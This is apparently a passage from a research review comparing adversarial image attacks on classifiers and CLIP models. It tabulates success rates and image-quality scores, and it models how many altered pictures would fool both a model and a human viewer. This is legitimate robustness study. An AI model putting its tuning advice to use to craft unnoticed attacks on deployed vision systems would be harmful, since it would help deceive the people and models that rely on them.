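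Zhao and colleagues tested how well people could detect faint noise at two strength limits. Participants saw 25 altered and 25 untouched pictures and labelled each one as altered or untouched. They recognised 42% of the altered pictures when the limit was 16/255 and 27.4% when it was 8/255. They also mislabelled more of the untouched pictures as altered in the 8/255 condition, so the two kinds were harder to tell apart at the lower limit.

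ALA's lightness curve comes closer to relighting. Huang and colleagues scored ALA's images with and without its two naturalness constraints, which apply to the range and distribution of lightness. Lower numbers in the last three columns are supposed to indicate better images.

| Version of ALA | Success on ResNet50 | LPIPS | PIQE | NIQE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Positive slopes, no constraints | 84.3% | 0.072 | 14.7 | 28.0 |
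| Positive slopes, both constraints | 74.0% | 0.039 | 13.5 | 25.6 |
| Negative slopes allowed | 94.2% | 0.080 | 14.0 | 28.3 |
| Negative slopes and random start | 99.0% | 0.195 | 16.2 | 38.3 |
| Full attack, with both constraints | 97.5% | 0.124 | 10.4 | 28.6 |

Adding the constraints improved all three scores in both cases. With positive slopes only, the success rate fell by ten percentage points. The full attack's success rate on ResNet50 barely fell, but only because the unconstrained version was stronger than it needed to be against that model. The constraints did weaken the full attack's transfer to other models.

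With positive slopes, the range constraint produced nearly all the effect. Alone, it reduced attack success to 73.7% and LPIPS to 0.041, while the distribution constraint alone left them at 83.7% and 0.066. Adding the distribution constraint to the range constraint raised success slightly, from 73.7% to 74.0%. An extra constraint can't raise the best achievable success rate, so the increase must come from the search.

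The full attack scores much better on PIQE than the version that merely allows negative slopes, but it scores worse on LPIPS and about the same on NIQE. A curve of attack strength against plausibility could therefore bend the opposite way if plausibility were measured with a different score.

The same problem affects Huang and colleagues' comparison with other attacks on ResNet50. MIM is a norm-bounded attack related to PGD, and FilterFool imitates photo-editing filters.

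| Attack | Success on ResNet50 | Transfer to VGG19 | LPIPS | PIQE | NIQE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ALA | 97.5% | 44% | 0.124 | 10.4 | 28.6 |
| FilterFool | 100% | 44% | 0.111 | 16.4 | 39.7 |
| EdgeFool | 99.3% | 34% | 0.127 | 12.2 | 38.7 |
| ColorFool | 90.6% | 31% | 0.208 | 13.4 | 44.6 |
| ACE | 96.8% | 62% | 0.297 | 12.8 | 41.6 |
| MIM, limit 4/255 | 95.7% | 30% | 0.051 | 4.3 | 30.4 |
| PGD, limit 2/255 | 92.9% | 5% | 0.005 | 8.1 | 47.5 |

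ACE transferred best but had the largest LPIPS distance. Huang and colleagues say that it achieves this transfer by sacrificing image quality. ColorFool had the second-largest distance but transferred less well than ALA, FilterFool or EdgeFool, so a large change does not guarantee a strong attack.

Huang and colleagues sensibly chose MIM's limit to make its image quality similar to ALA's, but the two match only on NIQE. By LPIPS and PIQE, MIM's images were less than half as distorted as ALA's. PGD had the worst NIQE score in the table, even though its changes of at most two brightness steps are practically invisible. MIM, which may change each value twice as far, scored much better. This is another reason to doubt that NIQE measures what a viewer would notice.

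Zhao and colleagues (not the team that studied faint noise) varied two visible features of the coloured triangle that MSLA adds to a photograph, its opacity and its maximum size. Success against all four versions of CLIP rose with both. It was low when the opacity was below 0.3, much higher at 0.5, and levelled off towards 0.7. The triangle's size is limited by a circle around it, whose radius could be up to 0.1, 0.2 or 0.3 times the picture's shorter side, so in a square picture the triangle could cover at most about 1%, 5% or 12% of the area. Triangles under the smallest limit had little effect, those under the middle limit did far more damage, and those under the largest did more still.

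The effect of size follows from the argument about looser limits, because an attacker who may use a large triangle may also use a small one. That argument does not apply to opacity, because the program fixes it at one value. An attack at 0.7 cannot use a triangle at 0.5, so only the experiment shows that more opaque triangles work better.

Zhao and colleagues used only the middle size in their main tests because the largest triangles resemble "a broad global occlusion". But they did not ask viewers to rate triangles at any setting, so they measured how attack strength changes but not how plausibility does. Even the smallest, faintest triangle might have looked odd to people, in which case using smaller triangles would have weakened the attack without making the images plausible.

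### The victim model's effect on the curve

Equally plausible images are much less effective against some models than others. GPT-4o gave ITA's optimised images nearly equal scores for all four versions of CLIP, yet accuracy fell by 51 points on OpenCLIP and by only 14 on EVA-CLIP. Testing only OpenCLIP would therefore make ITA look far stronger than testing only EVA-CLIP would.

A more robust model lowers the attack's success rate if the attacker fixes the amount of change in advance, but the pictures look the same. If the attacker instead keeps increasing the change until the model errs, the success rate may stay the same while the pictures get worse. This loss of quality may partly explain SCOOTER's low ratings, because its target model could withstand faint noise.

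Which model is more robust can depend on the attack. Under ITA, Meta-CLIP kept 64% accuracy and OpenCLIP 46%. Under MSLA's triangles, the order reversed, with 23% for Meta-CLIP and 29% for OpenCLIP. Changing the light across a whole scene seems to expose different weaknesses from adding a small coloured shape.

SCOOTER's ranking of attacks also depends on the victim model. Fazlija and colleagues showed the pictures that had fooled their robust ResNet-50 to an ordinary ResNet-50. It recognised 66% of Natural Color Fool's pictures but only 27% of ACA's, which people had found less obviously altered. Ranking the six attacks by this second model's errors gives a correlation with looking altered of only 0.43. These figures are not full success rates because they leave out the pictures that failed against the first model. They do show that the correlation of 0.83 was measured on one particular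 model and could differ for another.

### Success rates without a test of appearance

On the same photographs, MSLA reduced OpenCLIP's accuracy to 29% and ITA reduced it to 46%, but Zhao and colleagues report no naturalness scores for MSLA. MSLA's triangles may look at least as natural as ITA's changes, or they may have gained the extra 17 points by looking far stranger. The published figures therefore do not establish that MSLA is the better non-suspicious attack.

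An attacker who has to get past both a model and a person needs pictures that do both. The relevant figure is

share of usable pictures = success rate × share of successful pictures that the viewer accepts

SCOOTER tested attacks on 2,966 photographs. Natural Color Fool fooled the model with about 2,735 of them and AdvPP with 241. Suppose a viewer accepts 2% of Natural Color Fool's successful pictures and 40% of AdvPP's. Natural Color Fool then yields about 55 usable pictures and AdvPP about 96, although AdvPP's success rate is less than a tenth as high. If the viewer instead accepted 5% of Natural Color Fool's pictures, it would yield about 137, more than AdvPP. Fazlija and colleagues have published their individual ratings, so other researchers could replace these invented shares with measured ones.
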